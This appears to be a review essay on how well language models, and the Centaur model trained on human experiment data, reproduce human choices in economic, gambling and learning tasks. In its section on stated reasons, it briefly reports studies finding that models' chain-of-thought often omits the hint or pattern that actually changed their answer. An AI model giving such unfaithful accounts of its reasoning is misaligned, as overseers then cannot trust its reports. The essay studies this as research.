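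Reasoning did produce the predicted shift in attention for one kind of cue, in all four Qwen models. In this cue, the shopper says they are focused either on how the product would improve their experience or on completing the purchase and comparing the tradeoffs. That comes close to telling the models what to pay attention to, so they may have been following an instruction rather than making an inference, such as that quality matters more in a farm shop.

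The study's main limitation is that no people answered the same questions. Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from the theory and from earlier experiments, whose cues may have differed in important ways. They conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from human ones, but this follows only if the theory describes people correctly. People might also fail to show both shifts on these 50 comparisons. The more secure finding is that a match between the direction of a model's choices and people's is weak evidence that the weights behind the model's choices move as the theory says.

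### Scores and errors in learning tasks

The shopping questions were separate, so the models had nothing to learn from one to the next. In a learning task, the order of the choices also shows how someone responds to wins, losses and mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three such tasks to five models and 360 people, with 120 people per task. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

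In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Decks A and B pay more at once, but their larger losses make C and D better in the long run. All five models scored higher than people. Decks C and D have the same average payoff, so a player's score does not show which of the two the player prefers, but the penalties in D are rarer and larger. In the last ten rounds, people as a group drew from C and D about equally, though half of them could have preferred C and half D. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured D, while o4-mini and DeepSeek favoured C.

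Li and colleagues then fitted a learning model in which the expected value of a deck changes after each draw:

new value = A × old value + u(outcome)

In each round between draws from a deck, the deck's estimated value is multiplied by the same factor, A. If A is 0.9, an outcome from five rounds ago has 59 percent of its original weight, and if A is 0.5, it has 3 percent. All five models had a higher A than people and chose the deck with the highest estimated value more consistently.

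The researchers interpret this as a different way of learning. However, the prompt listed all of the model's earlier choices and their outcomes, while people saw their latest result and a running total and had to remember the rest. A person with a written record might also have a higher A, so the difference may come from the input rather than the learning process. Giving people the same list would test this.

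In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player bets between 5 and 95 percent of their points on a colour. All the models nearly always picked the more common colour, while people sometimes didn't. People bet little when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and much more when they were split 9 to 1. The models' bets changed much less. DeepSeek and o4-mini bet around 90 percent whatever the odds, and Gemini usually bet under 30 percent.

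Li and colleagues note that a lack of risk adjustment is associated with addiction and depression in people. In this game, however, betting the maximum every time gives the highest average score. With 100 points and a 60 percent chance of winning, a 95 percent bet leaves 0.6 × 195 + 0.4 × 5 = 119 points on average, and a 25 percent bet leaves 105. Someone who always bets the maximum may therefore be trying to maximise their average score. That would explain o4-mini's high bets but not Gemini's low ones, so flat betting probably has different causes in the two models.

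In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct answers in a row. The task separates perseverative errors, in which the player is still following the old rule, from other errors. People made fewer perseverative errors than other errors. Four of the models made more perseverative errors than other errors, but scored higher than people overall. DeepSeek scored about the same as people and had the same pattern of errors.

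Even a perfect player makes perseverative errors, so they are not necessarily a sign of rigidity. Suppose each card matches only one rule at a time. When the rule changes, a perfect player has no way of knowing and makes one perseverative error. Two rules are then left, and guessing between them adds half a non-perseverative error on average. Two-thirds of a perfect player's errors are therefore perseverative. The models' pattern may only reflect how few avoidable errors they made. To test whether they are rigid, a researcher should count only the perseverative errors after the unavoidable one.

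Researchers can also compare several theories of learning on the same choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this for mentalization, or working out what others believe or intend. In its inspection game, the player is always an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a program plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. In a simple theory, the player repeats moves that have brought high rewards. In a more sophisticated one, the player predicts the employer's next move from past moves. In a still more sophisticated one, the player also considers how their own moves will influence the employer. This last theory predicted people's choices best.

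With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash all earned less than people. All three earned more when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, but only GPT-4.1, whose average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, reached about the human level. Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though fewer than half of its predictions were right, so accurate predictions can't explain its improvement. Less repetitive play may explain it, since groups that switched more often generally earned more. The prompt also prescribes part of the process that the researchers were looking for, so GPT-5, which had no such prompt, provides better evidence. It earned about as much as people in this game, and did better than people at rock-paper-scissors by adapting to more sophisticated opponents.

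### Pushing a model towards human choices

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) observed the difference between models and people and tried to reduce it step by step. Their main task was an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is higher. If no bid reaches the reserve price, the seller keeps the item and earns nothing. The models played the seller for 60 rounds, each with 1, 4, 7 or 10 simulated bidders, and Feng and colleagues compared them with people from earlier experiments.

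First, the models played without help. Then they played with instructions to seek or avoid risk. Finally, GPT-4o received the first 30 rounds of a particular person's play and had to continue it.

| | Average reserve price | Variety of prices (entropy) | Items sold | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 5.08 | 76% | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o without help | 16.1 | 1.43 | 94% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o told to seek risk | 81.6 | 2.96 | 8% | 5.8 |
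| GPT-4o told to avoid risk | 20.7 | 1.67 | 63% | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o continuing a person's play | 27.1 | 4.62 | 76% | 33.5 |

An entropy of 5.08 corresponds to 34 equally common prices, and 1.43 to fewer than three. GPT-4o without help therefore played very differently from people, though it earned the same profit.

Feng and colleagues call the models' default strategy rational and conservative, partly because the models stopped raising their reserve prices once there were four bidders. People kept raising theirs, to nearly 40 with ten bidders. In theory, the best reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders, so the models look more rational in this respect. But the best price is about 42 for one of the experiment's two distributions of bidders' valuations and 63 for the other, far above the prices the models set.

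The mistake is most obvious with a single bidder, who pays exactly the reserve price. GPT-4o set it at about 2 on average. When most valuations are low, the expected profit from a reserve price r is

r × (1 − (r / 100)^(1/3))

which is about 1.5 at a price of 2 and 10.5 at a price of 42. The average profit hides this error because, with many bidders, the second-highest bid usually determines the price. A researcher who compared only profits would have concluded that GPT-4o was slightly better than people at selling.

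Telling the models to seek risk changed their prices in the expected direction, but by far too much. Having a model continue a person's play produced prices much closer to human ones. With this method, GPT-4o reproduced the human average, most of the variety in people's prices, and their tendency to raise prices when there were more bidders. In one example, though, it missed a person's sudden change of strategy.

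The results stayed almost the same when Feng and colleagues shuffled the order of the person's 30 rounds. They take this as a sign that GPT-4o extracts underlying patterns. It also suggests that the results do not depend on how the person learned from one round to the next, since shuffling removes that information. A program with no strategy, which picked at random from the person's earlier prices for the same number of bidders, might do about as well. Comparing GPT-4o with such a program would show how much it had picked up beyond the person's habits.

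The second task was deciding how many newspapers to order before knowing demand. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300, the best order is about 300 × (price − cost) / price. For a newspaper that costs 3 and sells for 12, that is 225. The models ordered close to this amount without help, while people's orders varied widely. The models' orders were again most human-like when they continued human play.

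### Stated reasons

Asking people how they decided is the most direct way to find out, but their answers may be wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why someone would make it, rather than by observing their own thinking.

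In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to if they speak them aloud while doing the task. Reports are less reliable when people have to give reasons or recall their thoughts later.

The explanations Ma collected in his dictator games were of this less reliable kind. He counted the words in each one with a standard program that sorts words into psychological categories. In earlier research on people, eight of these categories had predicted compassion and ten had predicted empathy. He reasoned that if the models resembled people, explanations with more of these words should accompany larger gifts. Across ten models, this was true in 31 of 80 tests for compassion and 21 of 100 for empathy. Llama 3.1 405B, which matched people on more persona and game factors than any other model, matched them on only 2 of the 8 compassion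 categories.

Word counts are too crude to support Ma's inference that the models lack the psychological processes behind human generosity. The empathy categories include verbs, adverbs and the word "I", whose frequency can change with a model's writing style. The categories also overlap. "Love" and "happy", for example, count as both positive emotion and general emotion. When a regression includes both categories, the coefficient for general emotion mostly reflects the remaining words, many of them negative. This may be why positive emotion went with larger gifts in eight models, while general emotion went with smaller gifts in five. Ma himself doubts that the method suits the trials in which models predicted other people's gifts.

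Chain-of-thought reasoning looks more like thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the answer. But it can leave out what drove the answer, as the shoppers' explanations did. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". On new questions, the models chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

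These experiments work because the researchers know what changed the answer, since they introduced it themselves. The same method would suit shopping agents. Cherep and colleagues found that the order of two products can strongly affect an agent's choice, so a researcher could count how often the agent's explanation mentions the order. Reasoning that omits a cause can still be informative. To test whether it affects the answer, researchers can cut it short or insert an error, then check whether the answer changes.

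The length of a model's reasoning may also contain information that its wording does not. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens a model wrote with the time people took on seven kinds of reasoning problem. The model wrote more on problems that took people longer, both within and across kinds. This suggests that the same problems are demanding for people and the model, but they may still solve them differently, because two very different methods can both take longer on a harder problem. These problems also had correct answers, unlike the choice in a dictator game. The equivalent test there would be whether the model writes more when people take longer to decide how much to give.

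### Looking inside the model

Researchers can inspect a model's internal workings directly if its developer has released them. At each layer of the network, a token's internal representation is a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the opponent will cooperate. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the language model may not use it when it makes its choice.

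To find out whether a representation affects a choice, researchers have to change the representation and measure what happens to the choice. They can shift it in a chosen direction (steering), replace part of it with values from another run (patching), or remove a direction from it. In a repeated game, they also have to let play continue after the change, because a different move changes what both players respond to afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) removes directions and replays the rest of the game.

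In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers trained probes to find what a model believed about its opponent, such as the opponent's strategy or secret card, and then steered the model towards a different belief. Its actions changed in a consistent direction, but only slightly. The model may have based its moves mostly on something else, or the probes may have found the belief imperfectly, since they had not performed very well before the steering.

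*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also used steering, with directions for altruism, forgiveness and expectations of others in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering changed how much money the model shared, but what it said sometimes didn't match what it chose. The direction for being altruistic was partly distinct from the one for expecting altruism from others. A similar separation in GPT-4o might explain why it cooperated almost every time in the games of Lu and colleagues but predicted that only about half of other players would.

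### A dictator game from the inside

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) followed his word counts by measuring and modifying a model's internal representations during a dictator game. Zhang and colleagues carried out the whole sequence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from finding internal features to changing the gift.

The researchers began with two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and subtracted the model's internal representation of one from its representation of the other. To interpret the difference, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers ranked them by how closely they aligned with the difference between the prompts, and kept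 only those that pointed the same way in eight other pairs of prompts with different wordings and amounts. They selected 2,048 of more than eight million features.

Next, they recorded which of these features were active on two groups of other tasks. One group involved quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and the other reasoning in several steps, such as school mathematics. They call the features that were more active on quick judgements System 1 and those more active on reasoning System 2, after a popular theory of human thinking, but stress that the labels do not mean the model thinks in these two ways.

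They then kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Patching the System 2 features this way reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the System 1 features and 0.6 for a random set of the same size from the remaining features. The two prompts' average gifts differed by 27 points, so the System 2 features accounted for more than a third of the difference.

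The researchers also combined the System 1 and System 2 features into a steering vector f for each layer and added it to the representation h:

h′ = h + α × f

A positive α pushes the model towards generosity and a negative α towards selfishness. This α is unrelated to envy. With no persona in the prompt, positive steering moved gifts towards an even split and negative steering moved them towards zero. The same vector also worked in other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with positive steering and 2.8 percent with negative steering.

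As a check, the researchers steered the model while it answered three short reasoning problems with numerical answers, and the answers hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the vector simply raises or lowers whatever number the model gives. The check is not very demanding, because a problem with one correct answer leaves less room for change than a decision about how much to give.

These experiments show that the features can cause the model to give more or less, which ordinary dictator games could not establish. They show less about why the model gives away nearly half when it has no persona. The researchers found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so the features may mainly represent how to follow that instruction. Researchers could remove the features under the neutral prompt, without pushing the model in the opposite direction, to test whether its usual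 giving depends on them.

The vector might also promote either equality or larger gifts. If the experimenter multiplies every gift by four, a dictator with 100 tokens who wants equal final amounts should give 20, because both players then have 80. If strong positive steering pushed gifts well past 20, the vector would be promoting larger gifts rather than equality. Zhang and colleagues ran games with this multiplier and found that positive steering increased gifts, but an increase alone does not show which of the two the vector promotes.

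The comparison with people is weaker still. Fairness features were mostly in the System 2 group, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this fits a theory in which people need self-control to overcome selfishness. But they identified System 2 features partly with mathematics problems, and a model has to do arithmetic to divide money. The features might therefore affect gifts through arithmetic rather than by overcoming a selfish impulse. The researchers also found far more features linked to negative emotion than to positive emotion, and suggest that the model's altruism may resemble avoiding guilt. But changing the emotion features had little effect on the gifts, which counts against that idea.

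To test for a shared process, researchers need a theory of human choice that specifies the steps between the situation and the decision. The Fehr-Schmidt model, for example, could be read as a claim that dictators represent the difference between the two players' final amounts. Researchers could look for that difference inside a language model, alter it, and check whether the gift changes as the formula predicts. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares methods researchers could use for this.

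Researchers cannot patch a person's thoughts in the middle of a decision, so evidence about how people decide has to come from other sources, such as response times, eye movements and brain scans. Researchers have also compared brain scans with Centaur's internal representations. Measures of people and models do not always correspond. Psychologists can study a shopper's attention by tracking their eyes, but attention in a language model means how strongly one token draws on another, which may have little to do with how much a price matters to the choice. Sun and colleagues therefore estimated attention from the models' choices. Making the same estimate for people would require having people answer the same questions.

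## Centaur: a model trained on human choices

The models described so far learned about people mainly from ordinary text. Centaur also learned from millions of choices that people had made in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. Its critics mostly accept that it predicts well, but they dispute how it does so and whether it behaves like a person when it plays a whole game by itself.

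### Ten million choices and a small adapter

Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote the experiments as text and called the dataset Psych-101. Each document covers one person's whole session. In a task about sorting shapes, for example, the document gives the instructions, describes a small white triangle, records which key the person pressed, gives the correct category and moves on to the next shape. To predict the person's twentieth choice, the model can use everything from the first nineteen rounds.

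The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left these parameters unchanged and added small adapters to the model's layers. If X is the input to a layer and W contains its original weights, the output becomes

Y = XW + α × X L₁ L₂

where α is a scaling factor and training adjusts only L₁ and L₂. Suppose W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. L₁ then has 10,000 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 10,000 columns, which makes 160,000 numbers in total. In Centaur as a whole, the adapters amount to 0.15 percent of the base model's parameters. Training them took about five days on one graphics processor.

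The training counted errors only in Centaur's predictions of what participants did, not in its predictions of the instructions or the next shape. Binz and colleagues trained the model on data from 90 percent of the participants and kept the other 10 percent for testing.

### What the scores mean

The main score is the negative log-likelihood. If the model gave probability p_i to the choice a person actually made in round i, the score over N choices is

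NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

A lower NLL is better. Taking exp(−NLL) converts the score back into a probability, the geometric mean of the p_i. If a model gave 90 percent to one human choice and 40 percent to another, the ordinary average is 65 percent but the geometric mean is 60 percent, because low probabilities reduce the geometric mean more.

| | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the human choice |
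|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B without the adapters | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |

Centaur's advantage of seven percentage points per choice compounds, so over ten typical choices it gives the sequence that a person actually chose more than three times the probability that the cognitive models give it.

The 64 percent is a probability, not a rate of correct predictions. A model that gave every human choice a probability of 64 percent would predict all of them correctly, because the chosen option would always be its most likely one. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026) reports an accuracy of "up to 64%", which probably comes from a different test in the same study. In that test, Centaur played a participant who had to predict other players' moves in economic games. It was right 64 percent of the time when the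 other players were people, and 35 percent when they were artificial agents with matched statistics. The human participants also found the artificial players harder to predict.

Centaur beat the specialised cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had one. Part of this lead may come from Binz and colleagues' decision to give each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants, although psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. One learning rate then has to fit both slow and fast learners, while Centaur can adjust its predictions to a person's earlier choices. Still, predicting the choices of new people is a reasonable test, and Centaur's ability to adapt to them is a strength. Orr and colleagues criticise the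 comparison for leaving out cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which model memory, learning and action within one system.

### New stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101, including a version of the two-step task. In the usual story, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70 percent of the time and to the other ship's planet otherwise. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, and each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly. Suppose ship A makes one of its rare trips to the other planet and the player finds treasure there. A model-free player, who repeats whatever paid off, takes ship A again, while a model-based player, who takes the ships' usual routes into account, switches to ship B because it usually goes to that planet.

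The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another test, called Maggie's farm, added a third option to a two-option task. A further test used logic problems from a law school admission exam. It differed most from the training data, because Psych-101 contained no experiments on logical reasoning.

| Probability of the human choice | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
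| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Maggie's farm | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur led each time, and also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. The result for Maggie's farm somewhat overstates its advantage. Guessing among three options gives 33 percent, so the cognitive model hardly worked, probably because its parameters came from a task with two options. Psych-101 contained tasks with more than three options, so a third option was not very new to Centaur.

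Other researchers have found that Centaur generalises less reliably to new material. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios and compared the answers of people and models. Centaur's answers correlated with people's better than two older GPT models' answers did, but none of the models consistently matched people's answers when the wording changed.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 much smaller models on Psych-101. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight comparable models assigned the human choice a probability of 58 to 60 percent, about as good as their reproduction of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the same eight ranged from 36 to 45 percent, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 beat the best model not trained on Psych-101. A good score on Psych-101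 is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict a new experiment well. Centaur, which is larger than any of these models, did better in its own tests on new experiments.

### Response times and brain scans

People usually take longer to choose when they are less sure. According to Hick's law, response time rises linearly with the entropy of the choice, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.69 for two equally likely options and 0.33 for a 90-10 split. Binz and colleagues computed the entropy of Centaur's predictions and compared it with nearly four million human response times. Their statistical model explained 87 percent of the variance using Centaur's entropy, 75 percent using Llama's and 77 percent using the cognitive models'. These figures include random effects, which account for stable differences between groups of responses, so entropy alone probably explains less.

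Da Pelo and colleagues object that the entropy comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned to match to human choices, so a good fit to response times mostly reflects the good fit to choices. This seems right about the process, since Centaur does not itself slow down on hard choices. But a researcher who only wants to know which questions people will find difficult could still use the entropy.

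The brain data came from 94 people who played the two-step task in a scanner. For each person and brain region, Binz and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted activity from Centaur's internal representations, then tested it on held-out scans. Centaur's representations predicted the activity better than Llama's did. In a second dataset, in which five people each read 1,000 sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny, a difference in correlation of 0.007 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013).

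Training on choices alone thus made Centaur's representations better at predicting brain activity. Orr and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily mean Centaur works like a brain. Any system that tracks the game has to register events such as rewards, and so does the player's brain. A regression can use this overlap to predict brain activity even if the model and the brain use the information in completely different ways.

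Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily such correlations arise. They asked ordinary language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions during the task, and the resulting patterns had average correlations of up to 0.93 with human patterns. However, they had given the models an example of a human pattern, and they acknowledge that the models may have partly reproduced it. Centaur's correlation peaked at about 0.37, but it was measured under a different procedure, so the two figures are not comparable.

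### From predictions to a theory

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, so no one can read it as a theory. Binz and colleagues suggest using it to find what a simpler theory is missing. In the one case they worked through, participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts who differed in reliability.

The researchers prompted a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain people's choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule predicted the choices better than the three rules in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. Its Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

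They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the either-or rule with a mixture in which expert i has the weight

w_i = σ × t_i + (1 − σ)

with t = 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from the most to the least reliable expert. If σ is 0, every expert counts equally, and if σ is 1, the most reliable expert who distinguishes the products decides. Suppose the most reliable expert likes product A and the two least reliable like product B. The either-or rule picks B by two votes to one. In the mixture, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so A wins if σ is above 0.62. The new rule scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and it fits on one line.

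Binz and colleagues' formula does not support their conclusion that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings, because a mixture of the two rules is also a weighted sum. With σ = 0.4, its weights are 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, while the weighted rule in the original study used 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for everyone. The new rule may have fit the choices better simply because its weights could differ between people, and choices alone can't show whether anyone has two rules in mind. The method did lead to a better formula, because the researchers used Centaur to pick out ten informative choices from many and saw what those choices had in common.

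### Predicting a choice and playing the game

For all the scores above, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and received the person's actual choice before predicting the next. An open-loop simulation is harder because the model has to play the whole game, and its prompt contains only its own earlier choices and their results.

Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with the rule "repeat the last choice". Suppose a game has 100 rounds and two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out 80 percent of the time and machine 2 pays out 20 percent, but they swap after round 50. A person plays machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change and plays machine 2 for the remaining 45. A rule that gives a 95 percent probability to the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the person's choices is about 92 percent. Its only miss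 is the switch, the event the experiment was designed to observe.

When the rule plays by itself, it switches machines about five times, at random moments, because rewards have no influence on it. It is as likely to move to the worse machine as to the better one. A model can therefore score very well at prediction even if it learns nothing when it plays.

When Namazova and colleagues ran this game, Centaur predicted choices better than a version of Llama 3.1 70B but simulated them worse. It responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept playing the machine that had stopped paying. Llama switched more convincingly. The choices they compared the models with came from a simple learning formula, though, not from people. It updates the estimated value V of a machine after a reward r by

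V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V)

so a few losses in a row are enough to make it switch. Some real people may be slower. This result therefore shows that Centaur can fail to learn from rewards when it plays alone, but not how far it is from people.

Another test used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which was not in Centaur's training data. A specialised model predicted and simulated people's choices better than Centaur did. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

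### One task, two results

Binz and colleagues had also run open-loop simulations, which they call a much stronger test than prediction. In the two-step task, some of Centaur's simulated players were model-free, some were model-based and some were a mixture, much like the human sample. Their findings conflict most directly with those of Namazova and colleagues on the horizon task, which was in Psych-101.

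In this task, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. With one free choice, it makes sense to take the machine that looks better, but with six it can help to try the less familiar machine first, because the player can use what they learn in later choices. People do explore more in the longer games, which is called the horizon effect.

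| | Binz and colleagues | Namazova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Average reward, and an "information bonus" for the less familiar machine | How often the player picks the better machine, by number of free choices and by round |
| People | Average reward of 52.8 | Explore more in long games, then settle on the better machine |
| Centaur | Average reward of 54.1, and a similar level of exploration | No horizon effect, and no comparable improvement over the rounds |

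Both results can be true. Suppose people value information about the less familiar machine at 2 points in short games and 8 points in long ones. A simulated player who values it at 5 points in both has the same average bonus but no horizon effect. Average reward is even less sensitive to this difference, since players who explore lose points early in the game and earn them back later. Binz and colleagues also counted rewards as equivalent if they differed by less than 3 points, about one standard deviation between people.

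Namazova and colleagues' measure is closer to the purpose of the task because it compares short games with long ones. But it doesn't distinguish between players who pick the worse machine to explore and those who pick it by mistake. Estimating the information bonus separately for short and long games, from the same simulated runs, would largely settle the question. For now, anyone who wants to use Centaur to plan a study of exploration has good reason to distrust it, since it may miss the effect they want to study.

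### Does Centaur use the task?

If Centaur predicts well partly because people tend to repeat their choices, it might not need information about the task. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) by separating the task information from the record of past choices. In some cases, Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the prompt contained no task information. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the past choices were removed. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

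Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of them, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The text gives the leafiness of each tree, the person's choice and the points it earned. Liu and Ding changed the prompt in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
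- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not obey, and again beat the cognitive models on all four.
- They removed everything except the choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

In every case, though, Centaur predicted significantly worse than with the full prompt, so it must have used some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

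They infer that Centaur does not really understand instructions. The test without instructions is weak evidence for this, because anyone who reads that a person rejected a leafy tree and would have earned 50 points by accepting it can work out most of the game. The order to answer "J" is also ambiguous. A participant should obey it, but Centaur was trained to forecast what participants do, and a forecaster who has just read that the participant keeps pressing other keys should ignore the order. The result is a problem mainly for anyone who wants to use Centaur as a participant in a new experiment, where following the instructions matters.

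The test with only the choices is the most informative because it removes all information about the task. But a model of learning that leaves out habit will predict choices less accurately than almost any model that accounts for repetition, so part of Centaur's lead may come from this omission in the cognitive models it was compared with.

Oh and Gobet tested what information such models use, working with small models trained in the same way as Centaur, not Centaur itself. They kept the layout of the prompt but replaced the contents of the stimuli and feedback with generic wording, so that a model could tell that a shape had appeared but not which one. The models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned, and their predictions became worse than guessing. A model that relied only on the order of past choices would have been unaffected, though some of the damage may have come from the odd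 wording, which the models had not met in training. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the rounds. The models' predictions stayed the same in a task with independent rounds but changed in one where each round depended on earlier answers, which also suggests that the models respond to how a task works.

Together, these studies make the pure shortcut explanation unlikely. Centaur probably uses both the task and the person's habits, in proportions that vary between tasks. Its overall score does not show how much it relies on each.

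### An untuned rival

Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether the training on human choices was necessary. In April 2026 they reported that Llama 4 Maverick, which had not trained on Psych-101, scored about 0.54 on the two-step task when it could look up information about the game's rewards, compared with 0.51 for Centaur. These scores mean that Llama gave the choices people made a probability of about 58 percent and Centaur about 60 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

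This result is less striking because the two scores measure different things. Centaur's score comes directly from its probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues had no access to Llama 4's probabilities, so they asked it for each choice 150 times and counted how often it gave the human answer. They also tested only 300 decisions, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models are equal.

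A bigger problem is that the information the model looked up included rewards for the round it was predicting, which a player learns only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed these rewards, the score rose to 0.669, or 51 percent, close to a coin toss. The experiment therefore does not show that an ordinary language model can replace Centaur on this task.

Their other argument does not depend on this result. They list four requirements for playing the two-step task as people supposedly do, and find that Centaur meets only one, which is remembering the first choice until the reward arrives. They argue that its memory has no human-like limit, that it does not adjust its parameters after a reward, and that it has no explicit map of which ship goes where. The point about memory is hard to dispute. The other two are less certain, because a network with fixed parameters can still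 update an estimate in its internal states as it reads the history, and it can represent a map that nobody built in. Finding out whether Centaur does either would require the kind of internal evidence that researchers collected for altruism in Llama.

### Prediction and explanation

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Binz and colleagues never gave Centaur severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. A good average score can hide a missing effect, and the horizon effect may be an example. Bowers and colleagues also report that Centaur behaves very implausibly when given absurd instructions or a simple change to an experiment, because it has none of the basic limits of a human mind. They add that even if Centaur passed all such tests, successfully predicting behaviour would not explain it.

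Orr and colleagues question what psychologists would learn if Centaur's predictions failed, since the fault could lie with the training data, the training method or any of 70 billion parameters, none of which corresponds to a claim about the mind. They note that the 2024 preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the Nature version is more careful. They also point out that many of the original participants looked at coloured shapes and pressed keys under time pressure, while Centaur reads a transcript. Nobody has tested whether people respond to the transcripts in the same way as to the original tasks.

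I find the objection about explanation convincing against treating Centaur as a theory, but less so against using it as a tool. One modest use, suggested by Oh and Gobet, is to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. If a theory assigns a probability of 57 percent to the choice a person made and a Centaur-style model assigns 64 percent, the theory is missing something. If both assign 64 percent, there may be little left to find. This comparison works only for the kinds of experiment the model was trained on.

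### Answers from the Centaur team

In the original study, Binz and colleagues anticipated some of the criticism. They acknowledge that Psych-101 draws mostly on Western, educated participants, leaves out experiments that do not translate into text, and contains little information about individuals. They present a unified theory as the next step. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that Binz said outside researchers need to validate the model, which is one reason the team released it freely. He also expected it to be "the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". Namazova and colleagues thank him for his advice on their evaluation.

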